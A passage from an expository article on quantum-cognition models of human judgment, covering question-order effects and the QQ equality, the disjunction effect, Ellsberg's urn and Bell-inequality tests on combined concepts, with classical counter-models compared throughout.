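Wang and Busemeyer first checked the equality on four Gallup polls that Moore had reviewed and on two experiments of their own. The table's third and fourth columns show how the percentage of yes answers to a question changed when it was asked second instead of first. The last column shows the share of disagreeing answers when the question named first in the row was asked first, minus the share when it was asked second.

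| Questions | People | Change for first named | Change for second named | Difference in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton / Gore honest? | 879 | +5.3 | −9.5 | −0.003 |
| Are Newt Gingrich / Bob Dole honest? | 814 | −6.8 | +2.7 | −0.003 |
| Do many whites dislike blacks / blacks dislike whites? | 945 | +12.3 | +9.9 | −0.019 |
| Should Pete Rose / Joe Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 968 | −12.3 | −12.7 | +0.151 |
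| The questions on racial hostility, in the laboratory | 224 | +22.7 | +15.4 | +0.076 |
| Affirmative action for minorities / women, in the laboratory | 224 | +6.9 | −5.4 | +0.043 |

The order effects go in every possible direction, but the difference in disagreement is close to zero in three of the four national polls. The two laboratory results are much weaker evidence because their samples are small. For the racial hostility questions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.20, which includes the value that counted as a failure in the baseball poll.

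*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to 72 datasets. According to Inside Science, these were the same four Gallup polls and two experiments, plus 66 Pew Research Center surveys. The national surveys had between 651 and 3,006 participants each. When question order changes the share of people who say yes to A and no to B, the equality requires the share who say no to A and yes to B to change by the same amount in the opposite direction. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report a correlation of −0.82 between the two changes across the 70 national surveys.

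That correlation matters because a survey with no order effect satisfies the equality automatically. If most of the surveys had been like that, passing the test would mean little. Sampling error also produces a negative correlation, but a weaker one, about −0.25 if each kind of disagreement makes up 20% of responses.

The result impressed people because the QQ equality has no parameters to fit, whereas psychologists usually adjust a model's parameters to match the data. The physicist Gerd Niestegge had derived the same relation in 2008 while studying the axioms of quantum theory, so it wasn't devised to match opinion polls either. Ohio State University's *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments* (2014) described the prediction as having "unusual accuracy for the social sciences". *Does the coexistence of literal and figurative meanings in metaphor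 comprehension*, a later study with 949 valid responses about metaphors, also found results close to the predicted line.

The best-known exception is the baseball poll. Before each question, Gallup's interviewers reminded people why the player was banned: Rose for gambling on games, and Jackson for taking money to fix the 1919 World Series. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality should fail here because it assumes that only the first answer changes a person's state before the second question, whereas in this poll the second reminder changed it too.

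*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the reminder could count as part of the question, leaving two longer questions with nothing in between, so the equality should hold again. The objection has some force, because most questions tell people something about their subject, and researchers could disagree about which ones give enough information to be exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover the unpaid French students whose answers about Linda violated the equality, since nobody gave them new information between the two questions.

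### Repeating the first answer

Wang and Busemeyer showed that Bayesian and Markov models do not generally satisfy the QQ equality, but some classical models do. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives a simple example as groundwork for testing a language model. In this model, each person answers the first question normally. With probability r, they repeat that answer for the second question without thinking about it. Otherwise, they answer the second question as if it had come first.

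Let a be the share who say yes to A when it comes first, and b the share who say yes to B when it comes first. The two answers can disagree only if the person doesn't repeat, so the probability of disagreement is

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b].

This is the same in both orders, because swapping a and b does not change it. There is still an order effect, because when B comes second, the share who say yes to it is ra + (1 − r)b, which differs from b by r(a − b).

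In the poll, a = 0.535 for Clinton and b = 0.762 for Gore, so the expression in square brackets is 0.482. The observed disagreement of about 0.223 then requires r to be 0.54. With that value, Gore should lose 12 points by coming second, and Clinton should gain 12. Among people who answered both questions, Gore lost 9.5 and Clinton gained 5.3. The predicted directions are right, but the predicted gain for Clinton is more than twice the actual one.

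Other polls fit the repetition model less well. Repetition always brings the two percentages closer together, but those for Gingrich and Dole moved further apart. If people repeat answers with a fixed probability, the order effect should also be proportional to the gap between the two percentages when each question is asked first. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction across their datasets, and Kang reports that the correlation was only 0.04. An anchoring model, in which people start from their first answer and adjust it, also has a problem, because it satisfies the equality only if the bias is the same in both orders.

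The evidence against repetition is strongest if everyone has the same tendencies. Kang proves that a mixture of different people still satisfies the equality if each person does and the mixture is the same in both orders. If people who prefer Gingrich repeat themselves more often than people who prefer Dole, the two percentages can move apart. But even such a mixture cannot explain the racial hostility poll, in which both percentages rose by about ten points. Each person's repetition shifts the answers to the two questions by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the changes must add up to zero for the whole group.

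The psychologists Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder took up Wang and colleagues' challenge to find a suitable classical account. In *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, they describe a class of repeat-choice models that predict the QQ equality either exactly or with high probability before any fitting. They report that these models account for the whole collection of surveys about as well as the quantum model. They also criticise the use of totals for a whole sample, because treating different respondents as alike can lead researchers to reject a correct classical model, although it doesn't necessarily harm the quantum one.

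Costello and Watts also argue for a classical explanation, in which order effects come from ordinary probability with some noise. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) cites their argument and looks for a classical explanation of its own. The equality is therefore good evidence against models that violate it, but it can't show that quantum probability is the cause. It would hold for any process in which the order of the questions affects which answers people give but not how often the two answers match.

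### Asking the first question again

The quantum model has a different problem if the interviewer returns to the first question. Someone who has called Clinton honest and then answered the question about Gore will probably call Clinton honest again, which psychologists call response replicability. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014), Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer and a colleague pointed out that conventional quantum models can produce either replicability or order effects, but not both for the same questions.

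After a person answers yes to question A, the arrow lies in the subspace for that answer, so asking A again immediately must produce another yes. If question B is asked in between, answering it moves the arrow into the subspace for the answer given. The person is certain to say yes to A again only if the arrow is still in the "yes to A" subspace after this move. This requires the two questions to be compatible for this arrow, in which case their order makes no difference.

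If the tilt in the flat model matched the disagreement in the Clinton–Gore poll, 0.777² + 0.223² = 65 per cent of people would repeat their answer about Clinton when asked again after the Gore question, and the other 35 per cent would reverse it. Models with more dimensions can bring the repeat rate closer to 100 per cent, but they can't reach it while keeping the order effect.

When Khrennikov and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested whether people repeat their answers in such cases. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 online workers about 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier research. For one pair, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate Barack Obama's performance as president, then their satisfaction with the country, then Obama again. They also had to memorise three-digit numbers,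 to make it harder to remember their earlier ratings.

Many ratings changed. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each person's changes across the 12 issues. It averaged about 10 points, but was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter. The quantum model also predicts that answers to A will be less stable when they are less closely related to answers to B. The results followed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 12 pairs.

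The experiment doesn't settle whether people would change their answers in an ordinary poll. The final question first reminded participants that they had just thought about the other issue, then asked for their opinion "AT THIS MOMENT". In *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision*, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) call the results controversial because of these instructions.

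Small changes on a slider also differ from changes between yes and no. Busemeyer and Wang's own model has 99 levels of belief, and it predicts that only about 10 per cent of people will cross the midpoint, even when the two questions are as different as the model's settings allow. This makes the model more believable than the flat one, but also hard to distinguish from a model in which everyone repeats their answer apart from random error.

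Busemeyer and Wang argue that random error can't explain why the question in between matters. However, if people rate some issues more carelessly than others, this will lower the correlations both between the two ratings of A and between A and B. Issues with a low correlation for one pair will then tend to have a low correlation for the other, as in the results. The experiment had no condition in which participants rated A twice in a row. Busemeyer and Wang left it out because the timing would have differed and people could have remembered their ratings more easily, but without it there is no direct measure of how much the ratings vary by chance. The quantum model predicts no variation in that condition, and Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues say there is very little evidence on whether this is true.

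### Ozawa and Khrennikov's model

Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, account for both replicability and order effects by dropping the rule that answering a question projects the arrow. They instead use quantum instruments, a more general description of measurement that physicists already had. An instrument specifies the probability of each answer and the state that follows it, and projection is only one way it can change the state.

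In the version that Busemeyer and colleagues describe, each person starts with a definite yes or no on both questions and belongs to one of three types. People with fixed views report them and never change. Others, who could be called conformers, answer the first question honestly and then change their view on the other question to match if it differs. Contrasters change their view on the other question if it matches the answer they have just given.

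The QQ equality follows because the order of the questions doesn't affect whether a person's two answers match. Conformers always give matching answers, contrasters always give different ones, and everyone else answers according to the views they already hold. Replicability also follows, because once a conformer has made the second view match the first, answering the second question gives them no reason to change the first view. They therefore repeat their original answer when asked again. The same is true of contrasters once their two views differ.

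A small number of conformers and contrasters is enough for the Clinton–Gore poll. The shares in this table are one choice that works.

| Type | Starting view | Share | Answers if Clinton comes first | Answers if Gore comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed views | both honest | 0.490 | both | both |
| Fixed views | only Clinton honest | 0.025 | only Clinton | only Clinton |
| Fixed views | only Gore honest | 0.178 | only Gore | only Gore |
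| Fixed views | neither honest | 0.213 | neither | neither |
| Conformers | only Gore honest | 0.074 | neither | both |
| Contrasters | both honest | 0.020 | only Clinton | only Gore |

Adding up the shares for each pair of answers gives 0.490, 0.045, 0.178 and 0.287 when Clinton comes first, and 0.564, 0.025, 0.198 and 0.213 when Gore does. All eight numbers are within 0.002 of the poll's figures. More than 90 per cent of these imaginary respondents have settled views, and most of the order effect comes from the 7 per cent who trust only Gore but want their two answers to agree.

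The model also accounts for the racial hostility poll, which repetition couldn't explain. Contrasters who start with no to both questions will say no to the first and yes to the second, so each question gets a higher percentage of yes answers when it is asked second. But the full model has 12 groups, one for each combination of type and starting view, and their shares can vary freely, so its close fit to any one poll is weak evidence for it. The QQ equality and replicability are better tests.

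This model is classical, although Ozawa and Khrennikov write it in quantum notation. Everyone starts in one of 12 definite states, and a fixed rule determines each answer and the next state, so the only probabilities are the shares of people in each group. The notation also allows arrows that lie between the states, but Busemeyer and colleagues note that a model including them is equivalent to one without them. Tull and Ozawa accept that the model is classical. They cite a later version of it as proof that simple deterministic rules can produce order effects, replicability and the QQ equality together, and they also give a general theorem that a classical model exists for any data of this sort.

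Supporters of projection can reply that Ozawa and Khrennikov chose the rules for conformers and contrasters because they give the right results. In Wang and Busemeyer's model, the QQ equality follows from a principle that the same researchers use to explain the Linda problem and other errors. To keep that principle, Busemeyer and colleagues describe two models that add a memory of earlier answers. In one model, everyone repeats their earlier answer when asked about Clinton again, while in the other some people form a fresh opinion. Both models still use tilted axes for the first two questions, so they keep the order effects and the equality.

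A classical model can include copying an answer from memory as easily as a quantum one can, so adding it favours neither. In Ozawa and Khrennikov's model, the repeated answer is still the person's opinion. But in the two models with tilted axes, someone can remember calling Clinton honest and say so again, even though answering the question about Gore has left them unsure whether they still believe it.

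## Choosing when a fact is unknown, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Ellsberg's urn

Learning a fact can change a person's choice, just as answering one question can change their answer to the next. This is puzzling only when the fact shouldn't matter. In a disjunction effect, people would make the same choice whichever way a fact turned out, but they choose differently when they don't know it.

Amos Tversky and the psychologist Eldar Shafir introduced the effect in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, published in 1992. They asked 98 people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now play it again. Participants first supposed that they had won. A week later they supposed that they had lost, and ten days after that they supposed that they would not learn the result until they had decided. After a supposed win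 69 per cent would play again, and after a supposed loss 59 per cent would, but only 36 per cent would when the result was unknown. The figures were almost the same (69, 57 and 38 per cent) when three separate groups of 71 people each saw one version.

*Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (Aerts and D'Hooghe, 2008) describes another of Tversky and Shafir's problems. A tired student has taken a hard exam and can buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of the participants told they had passed, 54 per cent bought it, as did 57 per cent of those told they had failed. Only 32 per cent bought it when the result was due two days later. They could also pay $5 to keep the offer open until then.

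Theorists most often quote figures from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Shafir and Tversky's participants played a series of these games, facing a different student in each. They defected in 97 per cent of games when told that the other player had defected, 84 per cent when told that the other had cooperated, and 63 per cent when not told the other's choice.

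### One person's choices and a group's averages

These results seem to break two classical rules. The sure-thing principle applies to a single person, who should defect without knowing the other player's choice if they would defect in either case. The law of total probability applies to rates of defection. If people who are told nothing each expect either defection or cooperation, and act as if they had been told so, their rate must lie between 84 and 97 per cent.

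Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, object that learning a fact is a different event from the fact itself. If people actually play the first gamble but nobody tells them the result, those who won are no more likely to play again than those who lost, because neither group knows what happened. The law of total probability holds among these people, and separately among people who do learn the result, but it does not relate the choices made in one situation to those made in the other.

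A low rate of playing again when the first result is unknown need not break the sure-thing principle either. Suppose half of a population would play again only after a win, because they could afford to, and the other half only after a loss, to get their money back. If none of them would play without knowing the result, the rates are 50 per cent after a win, 50 per cent after a loss and 0 per cent when the result is unknown. Nobody has broken the principle, because nobody would play again after both a win and a loss.

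Gelastopoulos and Le Mens work out when group figures do reveal a violation by counting the people who must make the same choice in both known cases. If 90 per cent would play after a win and 80 per cent after a loss, at most 10 + 20 = 30 per cent would refuse in at least one case. At least 70 per cent would therefore play in both, and the principle requires them to play when the result is unknown. In general, the minimum rate for the unknown case is the sum of the two known rates minus 100 per cent, and the maximum is their sum. Any rate within these limits could come from people who all obey the principle.

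| Problem | Rates when the fact is known | Minimum when unknown | Observed when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second gamble, separate groups | 69% and 57% | 26% | 38% |
| Hawaii holiday | 54% and 57% | 11% | 32% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 97% and 84% | 81% | 63% |

Only the Prisoner's Dilemma figure falls below its minimum, which means that in at least 18 per cent of cases participants defected in both known versions of a game and cooperated in the unknown one. The holiday figures can be explained without such a reversal. Some students may want to go only to celebrate and others only to console themselves, and for both groups it is worth paying $5 to know the exam result before deciding.

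The 98 people who answered all three versions of the gamble provide more direct evidence. Of the 40 who would play both after a win and after a loss, 26 refused when the result was unknown. Another 4 refused after both known results but played when the result was unknown, so 30 of the 98 broke the principle.

However, chance would produce that number if everyone had the same tendencies and each answer were a separate random draw. With rates of 69, 59 and 36 per cent, the first kind of violation has a probability of 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 = 0.26, and the second 0.31 × 0.41 × 0.36 = 0.05, for a total of 30 people in 98. The other six patterns of answers match the same calculation to within about one percentage point. So the individual answers add little information to the three overall rates. They are evidence, though, against a population split between people who play only after a win and people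 who play only after a loss, because answers after a win and after a loss would then be negatively related. But chance doesn't explain why people were so much less willing to play when they didn't know the result.

### A mixed record of replications

The gamble's result has been hard to reproduce. In 2001, Kühberger, Komunska and Perner found no significant effect in any of several versions, including one with the original stakes in Austrian schillings and one in which students believed they were risking their own money. In 2007, Lambdin and Burdsal ran their own experiment and replied that only people who would play again whether they had won or lost can test the sure-thing principle, and that by this standard the Austrian results might still show an effect.

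The largest of these studies of the gamble was Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos's *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (2020). Its main experiment had 1,119 participants with complete records, of whom 822 passed the attention checks. The researchers varied the stakes, from winning $50 or losing $25 up to winning $400 or losing $200, and whether people first saw the gambles with known or unknown results.

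The next table covers experiments in which the same people answered all three versions. The figures for Broekaert and colleagues are for the original stakes, and the Austrian experiment used lower stakes. The last column gives the share of people who would play after a win and after a loss but not when the result was unknown.

| Experiment | People | After a win | After a loss | Unknown | Violation |
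|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | 27% |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 35 | 80% | 38% | 43% | 9% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64% | 47% | 39% | 16% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, mixed order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% | 5% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% | 8% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% | 7% |

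Lambdin and Burdsal's figures show a small disjunction effect. In the last row the effect is reversed, because people were most willing to play when they didn't know the result. This reversal was clearest among the more cautious participants, who turned down at least one of ten ordinary single gambles. When the known results came first, this group showed a slight disjunction effect, but it was no longer significant once Broekaert and colleagues corrected for tied scores. They found no evidence that people broke the sure-thing principle itself.

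Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated the gamble and the holiday problem with 890 people online. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". The effect size, Cramér's V, runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For the holiday problem it was 0.30, compared with 0.22 in 1992. For the gamble it fell from 0.26 to 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. So only the holiday effect replicated, and it is the one that people who obey the sure-thing principle could more easily produce.

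### Missing reasons

Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people need a reason to act. People who have won can play again with their winnings, and people who have lost can try to win their money back. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason, and is reluctant to work through the two cases and see that both lead to the same choice.

A version of this explanation uses prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and losses count for more. Suppose that a gain is worth its square root and a loss costs twice its square root. A winner compares keeping $200 with an even chance of being $400 or $100 ahead:

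keep: √200 = 14.1

play: ½ × √400 + ½ × √100 = 15

A loser compares staying $100 behind with an even chance of being $100 ahead or $200 behind:

stop: −2 × √100 = −20

play: ½ × √100 − ½ × 2√200 = −9.1

Someone who won the first gamble and someone who lost it should both play again. But someone who ignores the first gamble because its result is unknown compares 0 for refusing with ½ × √200 − ½ × 2√100 = −2.9 for playing, and refuses. If they had considered a win and a loss separately, they would have chosen to play.

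Tversky and Shafir support their explanation by noting that people obey the principle once they become aware of what they would do in each case. This could also explain why the effect is weaker when the versions appear side by side instead of days apart. But Broekaert and colleagues' findings fit the explanation badly. People who had just chosen for both known results should have shown the smallest effect, yet only that group showed any sign of one. In the prospect-theory version, people who know the result should also become more willing to play again as the stakes rise, but participants became less willing.

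*Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) similarly explains choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma by people's failure to consider each branch of the decision separately. It also suggests "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their own choice could influence the other player's, without really believing it. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5 and cooperating with a defector 0. Someone who acts as if the other will match their choice 80 per cent of the time expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 from defecting. Once they know what the other player did, there is nothing left to influence, and defecting pays more. People who think this way keep the sure-thing principle's arithmetic but set aside its assumption that a choice can't affect the unknown fact.

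### How much interference the quantum rules allow

In the quantum account, people who have been told nothing have not settled on an expectation about the other player. Their state vector lies between "the other defects" and "the other cooperates", and an interference term changes the probability that they defect. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, set out the standard version. If p is the probability that a person would say "defect" when asked what the other will do, then

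P(defect) = 0.97p + 0.84(1 − p) + interference.

With p = 0.5, the first two terms give 0.905, so the observed 0.63 requires interference of −0.275.

The geometry doesn't allow that much. Whatever probability defection loses, cooperation must gain. The part of the state vector along "the other defects" casts a shadow on "I cooperate" with a squared length of 0.03p, because 3 per cent cooperate with a known defector. The part along "the other cooperates" casts one with a squared length of 0.16(1 − p). The shadows reinforce each other most when they point in the same direction, so

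P(cooperate) ≤ (√(0.03p) + √(0.16(1 − p)))².

For p = 0.5, the limit on the cooperation rate is 0.164. The highest limit for any p is 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19, so at least 81 per cent must defect, but the observed defection rate was 63 per cent. Adding dimensions or giving each participant a different state vector doesn't raise the highest limit.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's test has the same minimum of 81 per cent. The same calculation gives the minimum for any pair of known rates, and a matching one gives the maximum. Any three rates that this quantum model can produce could therefore also come from people who all obey the sure-thing principle. For the 98 people offered the second gamble, the minimum is 28 per cent, so interference can account for the observed 36. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the group figures show a violation, the standard model fails. It can fit these figures if being told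 the other player's move does more than settle what the person expects, for example by changing how they weigh the payoffs, but this requires extra parameters.

In a more detailed approach, Broekaert and colleagues built matching quantum and Markov models of how beliefs and intentions change while a person decides about the second gamble. Only the quantum model described all the main results, including the reversal with order. But their Markov model is again narrow. Its four states combine believing that the first gamble was won or lost with playing or stopping, and none represents someone who believes neither.

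Critics often complain that quantum models succeed by adding parameters. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018) reply in *Modeling Human Decision-making* that their models follow from a general theory of how contexts change states, so success on many datasets supports the theory. This defence is strongest where the theory rules out some results. The standard model does this with its limit of 81 per cent, but the best-known data violate that limit.

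### People with uncertain expectations

Nasu and Maruyama offer a classical model that does fit the Prisoner's Dilemma. They accept that the relevant event is what a participant expects the other player to do, not what that player does. But they point out that the usual classical model assumes every participant is certain of the other player's move, and their own model adds participants who are unsure.

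Suppose 10 per cent are sure that the other player will defect, 10 per cent are sure that the other will cooperate, and 80 per cent are unsure. If people who are sure behave like people who have been told, the unsure group's rate q must satisfy

0.1 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.84 + 0.8q = 0.63,

which gives q = 0.56. The law of total probability now holds, with three groups in the weighted average instead of two. Nasu and Maruyama prove that such a model can fit any three rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent.

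The proof shows that the data don't require quantum probability, or any other departure from the classical rules. But a model that can fit any three rates would also have fitted a defection rate of 5 or 99 per cent in the unknown case, so it doesn't explain why the rate was 63. The 56 per cent comes from the data, and the model doesn't explain why unsure people should defect less than people who are sure of either move, so the original puzzle remains for this smaller group. Quasi-magical thinking, for example, could explain it, and the model would then show how many people need to think that way.

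An experiment could test the idea by asking participants how likely the other player is to defect. If the model is right, those who answer near 0 or 100 per cent will behave like people who have been told the other player's choice, and the low rate will come from those in between. Answering the question might change what participants choose, as the quantum account implies, so a control group would have to play without being asked. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens note that a few experimenters have asked participants to guess the unknown fact instead of revealing it, and that their objection doesn't apply to those studies.

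Other classical models add more realistic dynamics or hidden types of people. Nasu and Maruyama report that one attempt with hidden types needed an increasingly complicated structure, so its creators preferred a quantum-like network.

### Ellsberg's urn

In the second gamble, people knew the chances of having won or lost were even. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg considered choices in which people don't know the chances. *A Generalized Probability Framework to Model Economic Agents' Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Haven and Sozzo, 2018) uses his example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays as follows.

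| | Red (30 balls) | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $0 | $12 |
| Bet 3 | $12 | $12 | $0 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $12 | $12 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they are maximising expected utility and want the $12, the first preference means that

P(red) > P(black),

and the second means that

P(yellow) + P(black) > P(red) + P(yellow).

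P(yellow) cancels, leaving P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. So no set of additive probabilities fits both choices.

Like the choices in Allais's example, these break the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in the yellow column, which is the same for both bets in a pair. Fewer people choose bets 2 and 3, which breaks the principle in the opposite direction.

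People usually choose bets 1 and 4 because the chances of winning are known, one third for bet 1 and two thirds for bet 4, while the chances for bets 2 and 3 depend on the unknown mixture. Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

### Worst cases and non-additive weights

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that people use a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its worst case. Suppose someone thinks that the chance of black could be anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12, with yellow making up the rest of the two thirds. If utility is proportional to money, the four bets are worth

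bet 1: 1/3 × $12 = $4

bet 2: 1/4 × $12 = $3

bet 3: (1/3 + 1/4) × $12 = $7

bet 4: 2/3 × $12 = $8.

This gives both of Ellsberg's preferences. The contradiction disappears because the worst case for bet 2 is an urn with few black balls, while the worst case for bet 3 is an urn with few yellow balls. Someone who judged each bet by its best case would choose bets 2 and 3.

Schmeidler published another model the same year, in which each event has a single weight, but the weights needn't add up as probabilities do. It gives the same values if red has a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 1/4 each, "red or yellow" 7/12, and "yellow or black" 2/3. Yellow and black together weigh more than the sum of their separate weights, because only the total number of yellow and black balls is known. For bets with several prizes, the model starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each step up in utility,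 multiplied by the weight of winning at least that prize.

The two models agree here because the weights are the lowest probabilities in the set, but they can disagree when the weights don't come from such a set. Suppose a person is indifferent between $12 on black and $9 on red, so that the lowest probability of black is 1/4. A worst-case chooser who treats yellow and black alike should then be indifferent between $12 on "red or yellow" and $10.50 on "yellow or black", since the lowest expected value of each bet is $7. The model that uses weights can give "red or yellow" a separate weight, so it needn't make that prediction.

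A quantum model can avoid Ellsberg's contradiction only if the state vector differs between the two pairs of bets or the act of choosing changes it. With any single fixed vector, the three colours lie along axes at right angles, so their probabilities add up classically and the contradiction remains. Haven and Sozzo argue that the vector should include people's attitude to ambiguity, and that the probabilities come into being only when a person faces a particular choice. Their model describes how people choose, not how they should. Its predictions for the four bets can resemble those of worst-case choice, which also uses different probabilities of black for bets 2 and 3.

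### Tests that separate the models

The disjunction effect is one such test. Neither ambiguity model allows it in the second gamble, where the chances are known and both models reduce to expected utility. They don't allow it in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, because if a person prefers to defect whichever move the other makes, defection is better under every probability in the set and so has the better worst case. The model that uses weights also favors defection. Ellsberg's choices and the disjunction effect both count as violations of the sure-thing principle, but a model that explains Ellsberg's choices needn't explain the disjunction effect.

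*Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) also concludes that non-additive weights can't explain the disjunction effect. It defines a conditional weight as a ratio, like a conditional probability, and finds that the weight of an action can't fall below both of its conditional weights. This result requires the weights of a fact and its opposite to add up to 1, but for black and not black in Ellsberg's urn, they add up to only 1/4 + 7/12 = 5/6. The argument from the person's preferences doesn't depend on that sum.

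Haven and Sozzo also point to a challenge from the economist Mark Machina. In one of his examples, half the balls in an urn are numbered 1 or 2 and the other half are numbered 3 or 4, but the proportions within each half are unknown.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Bet B | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Bet C | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
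| Bet D | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Bet D is bet A with the numbers reversed, and bet C is bet B reversed. Nothing distinguishes the two halves of the urn, so someone who prefers B to A should prefer C to D. A and B both pay at least $4,000 on a 1, 2 or 3, and differ only in whether the top prize is on 2 (A) or 3 (B). C and D both pay at least $4,000 on a 2, 3 or 4, and differ only in whether the top prize is on 2 (C) or 3 (D). In the model with non-additive weights, someone who prefers B to A must therefore give 3 more weight than 2, and so must prefer D to C. The model fits the symmetry of the urn only if the person is indifferent between A and B and between C and D. Worst-case choice also gives A and B equal values if the person allows the same range of proportions in each half.

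Olivier L'Haridon and Lætitia Placido tested the example in 2010, and more than 70 per cent of their participants made choices that the model with non-additive weights rules out. Haven and Sozzo see such cases as evidence that a non-classical probability model is needed. A quantum model whose state vector may differ for each pair of bets can accommodate these choices, but it could also accommodate the opposite ones. A stricter test would be to set the vectors and a rule for how they change using Ellsberg's bets, then predict people's choices in Machina's.

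## Bell tests on combined concepts

Each finding in the earlier sections that ruled out one classical model left another that still fitted. This was inevitable for questions asked one after another, because Tull and Ozawa proved that a Markov model can fit any such data as long as earlier answers don't depend on which questions come later. Experimenters can usually meet this condition by not announcing the questions in advance. To challenge classical models more seriously, quantum theorists have applied a test from physics, the Bell inequality, to people and later to language models.

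### A state that remembers the answers so far

The proof builds a model in which a person's state is simply a list of the questions asked so far and the answers given. When a new question comes, the model answers it as often in each way as people with the same list did in the experiment. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the list starts empty, and the model calls Clinton honest with probability 0.535. With "Clinton: yes" on the list, it calls Gore honest with probability 0.490 ÷ 0.535 = 0.916. Multiplying the two gives back 0.490, the share who called both men honest. Longer sequences work in the same way, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it:

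P(a) × P(a, b)/P(a) × P(a, b, c)/P(a, b) = P(a, b, c).

If an interviewer alternates between two yes-or-no questions, the classical model needs 3 states for a sequence of two answers and 1,023 for a sequence of ten. It explains nothing, since its probabilities are copied from the results. Tull and Ozawa accept this, and say that a quantum model with very few parameters would still be compelling if it explained a large set of data. Since a classical model is possible, the case for quantum models of sequential answers has to rest on explaining the data with few parameters and on predictions made in advance, such as the QQ equality.

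### The inequality and its limits

Tull and Ozawa suggest looking instead at joint decisions, in which a person answers two questions at once about separate things. In one of their proposed experiments, people watch a video and answer one question about the sound (either "Was it loud?" or "Was it far away?") and one about the picture (either "Was it red?" or "Was it natural?"). Each person gets only one of the four possible pairs of questions.

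Call the sound questions A and A′ and the picture questions B and B′, and score yes as +1 and no as −1. E(A, B) is the average product of the two scores, which equals the share of people whose answers agree minus the share whose answers disagree. Now suppose that everyone already has a definite answer to all four questions, a, a′, b and b′. Then

a′b′ + a′b + ab′ − ab = a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b).

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, it is the other way round. The total is therefore 2 or −2 for each person, and the average over many people must satisfy

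−2 ≤ E(A′, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A, B′) − E(A, B) ≤ 2.

This is the CHSH inequality, which four physicists published in 1969 as a version of John Bell's 1964 inequality. It also holds if people answer partly at random, as long as each answer depends only on its own question and the person's state of mind.

Pairs of quantum particles can exceed this limit and reach 2√2, or about 2.83. They must be entangled to do this, meaning that their joint state cannot be fully described by describing each particle separately. The largest arithmetically possible value is 4.

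The test also requires no-signalling, which means that the answers to A must have the same overall frequencies whether the other question is B or B′. Physicists can enforce this by measuring two particles so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time. Without that separation, someone who hears both questions can easily break the limit by giving matching answers to three of the pairs and opposite answers to the fourth, which scores 4.

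Even data that satisfied no-signalling and exceeded the Bell limit would not rule out every classical model. Tull and Ozawa prove that a Markov model can reproduce such data if both decisions use the same memory. The inequality rules out only classical models in which separate parts of the mind produce the two answers without communicating. Distance justifies assuming that particles don't communicate, but the assumption needs a different justification for parts of one person's mind.

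### "The Animal Acts"

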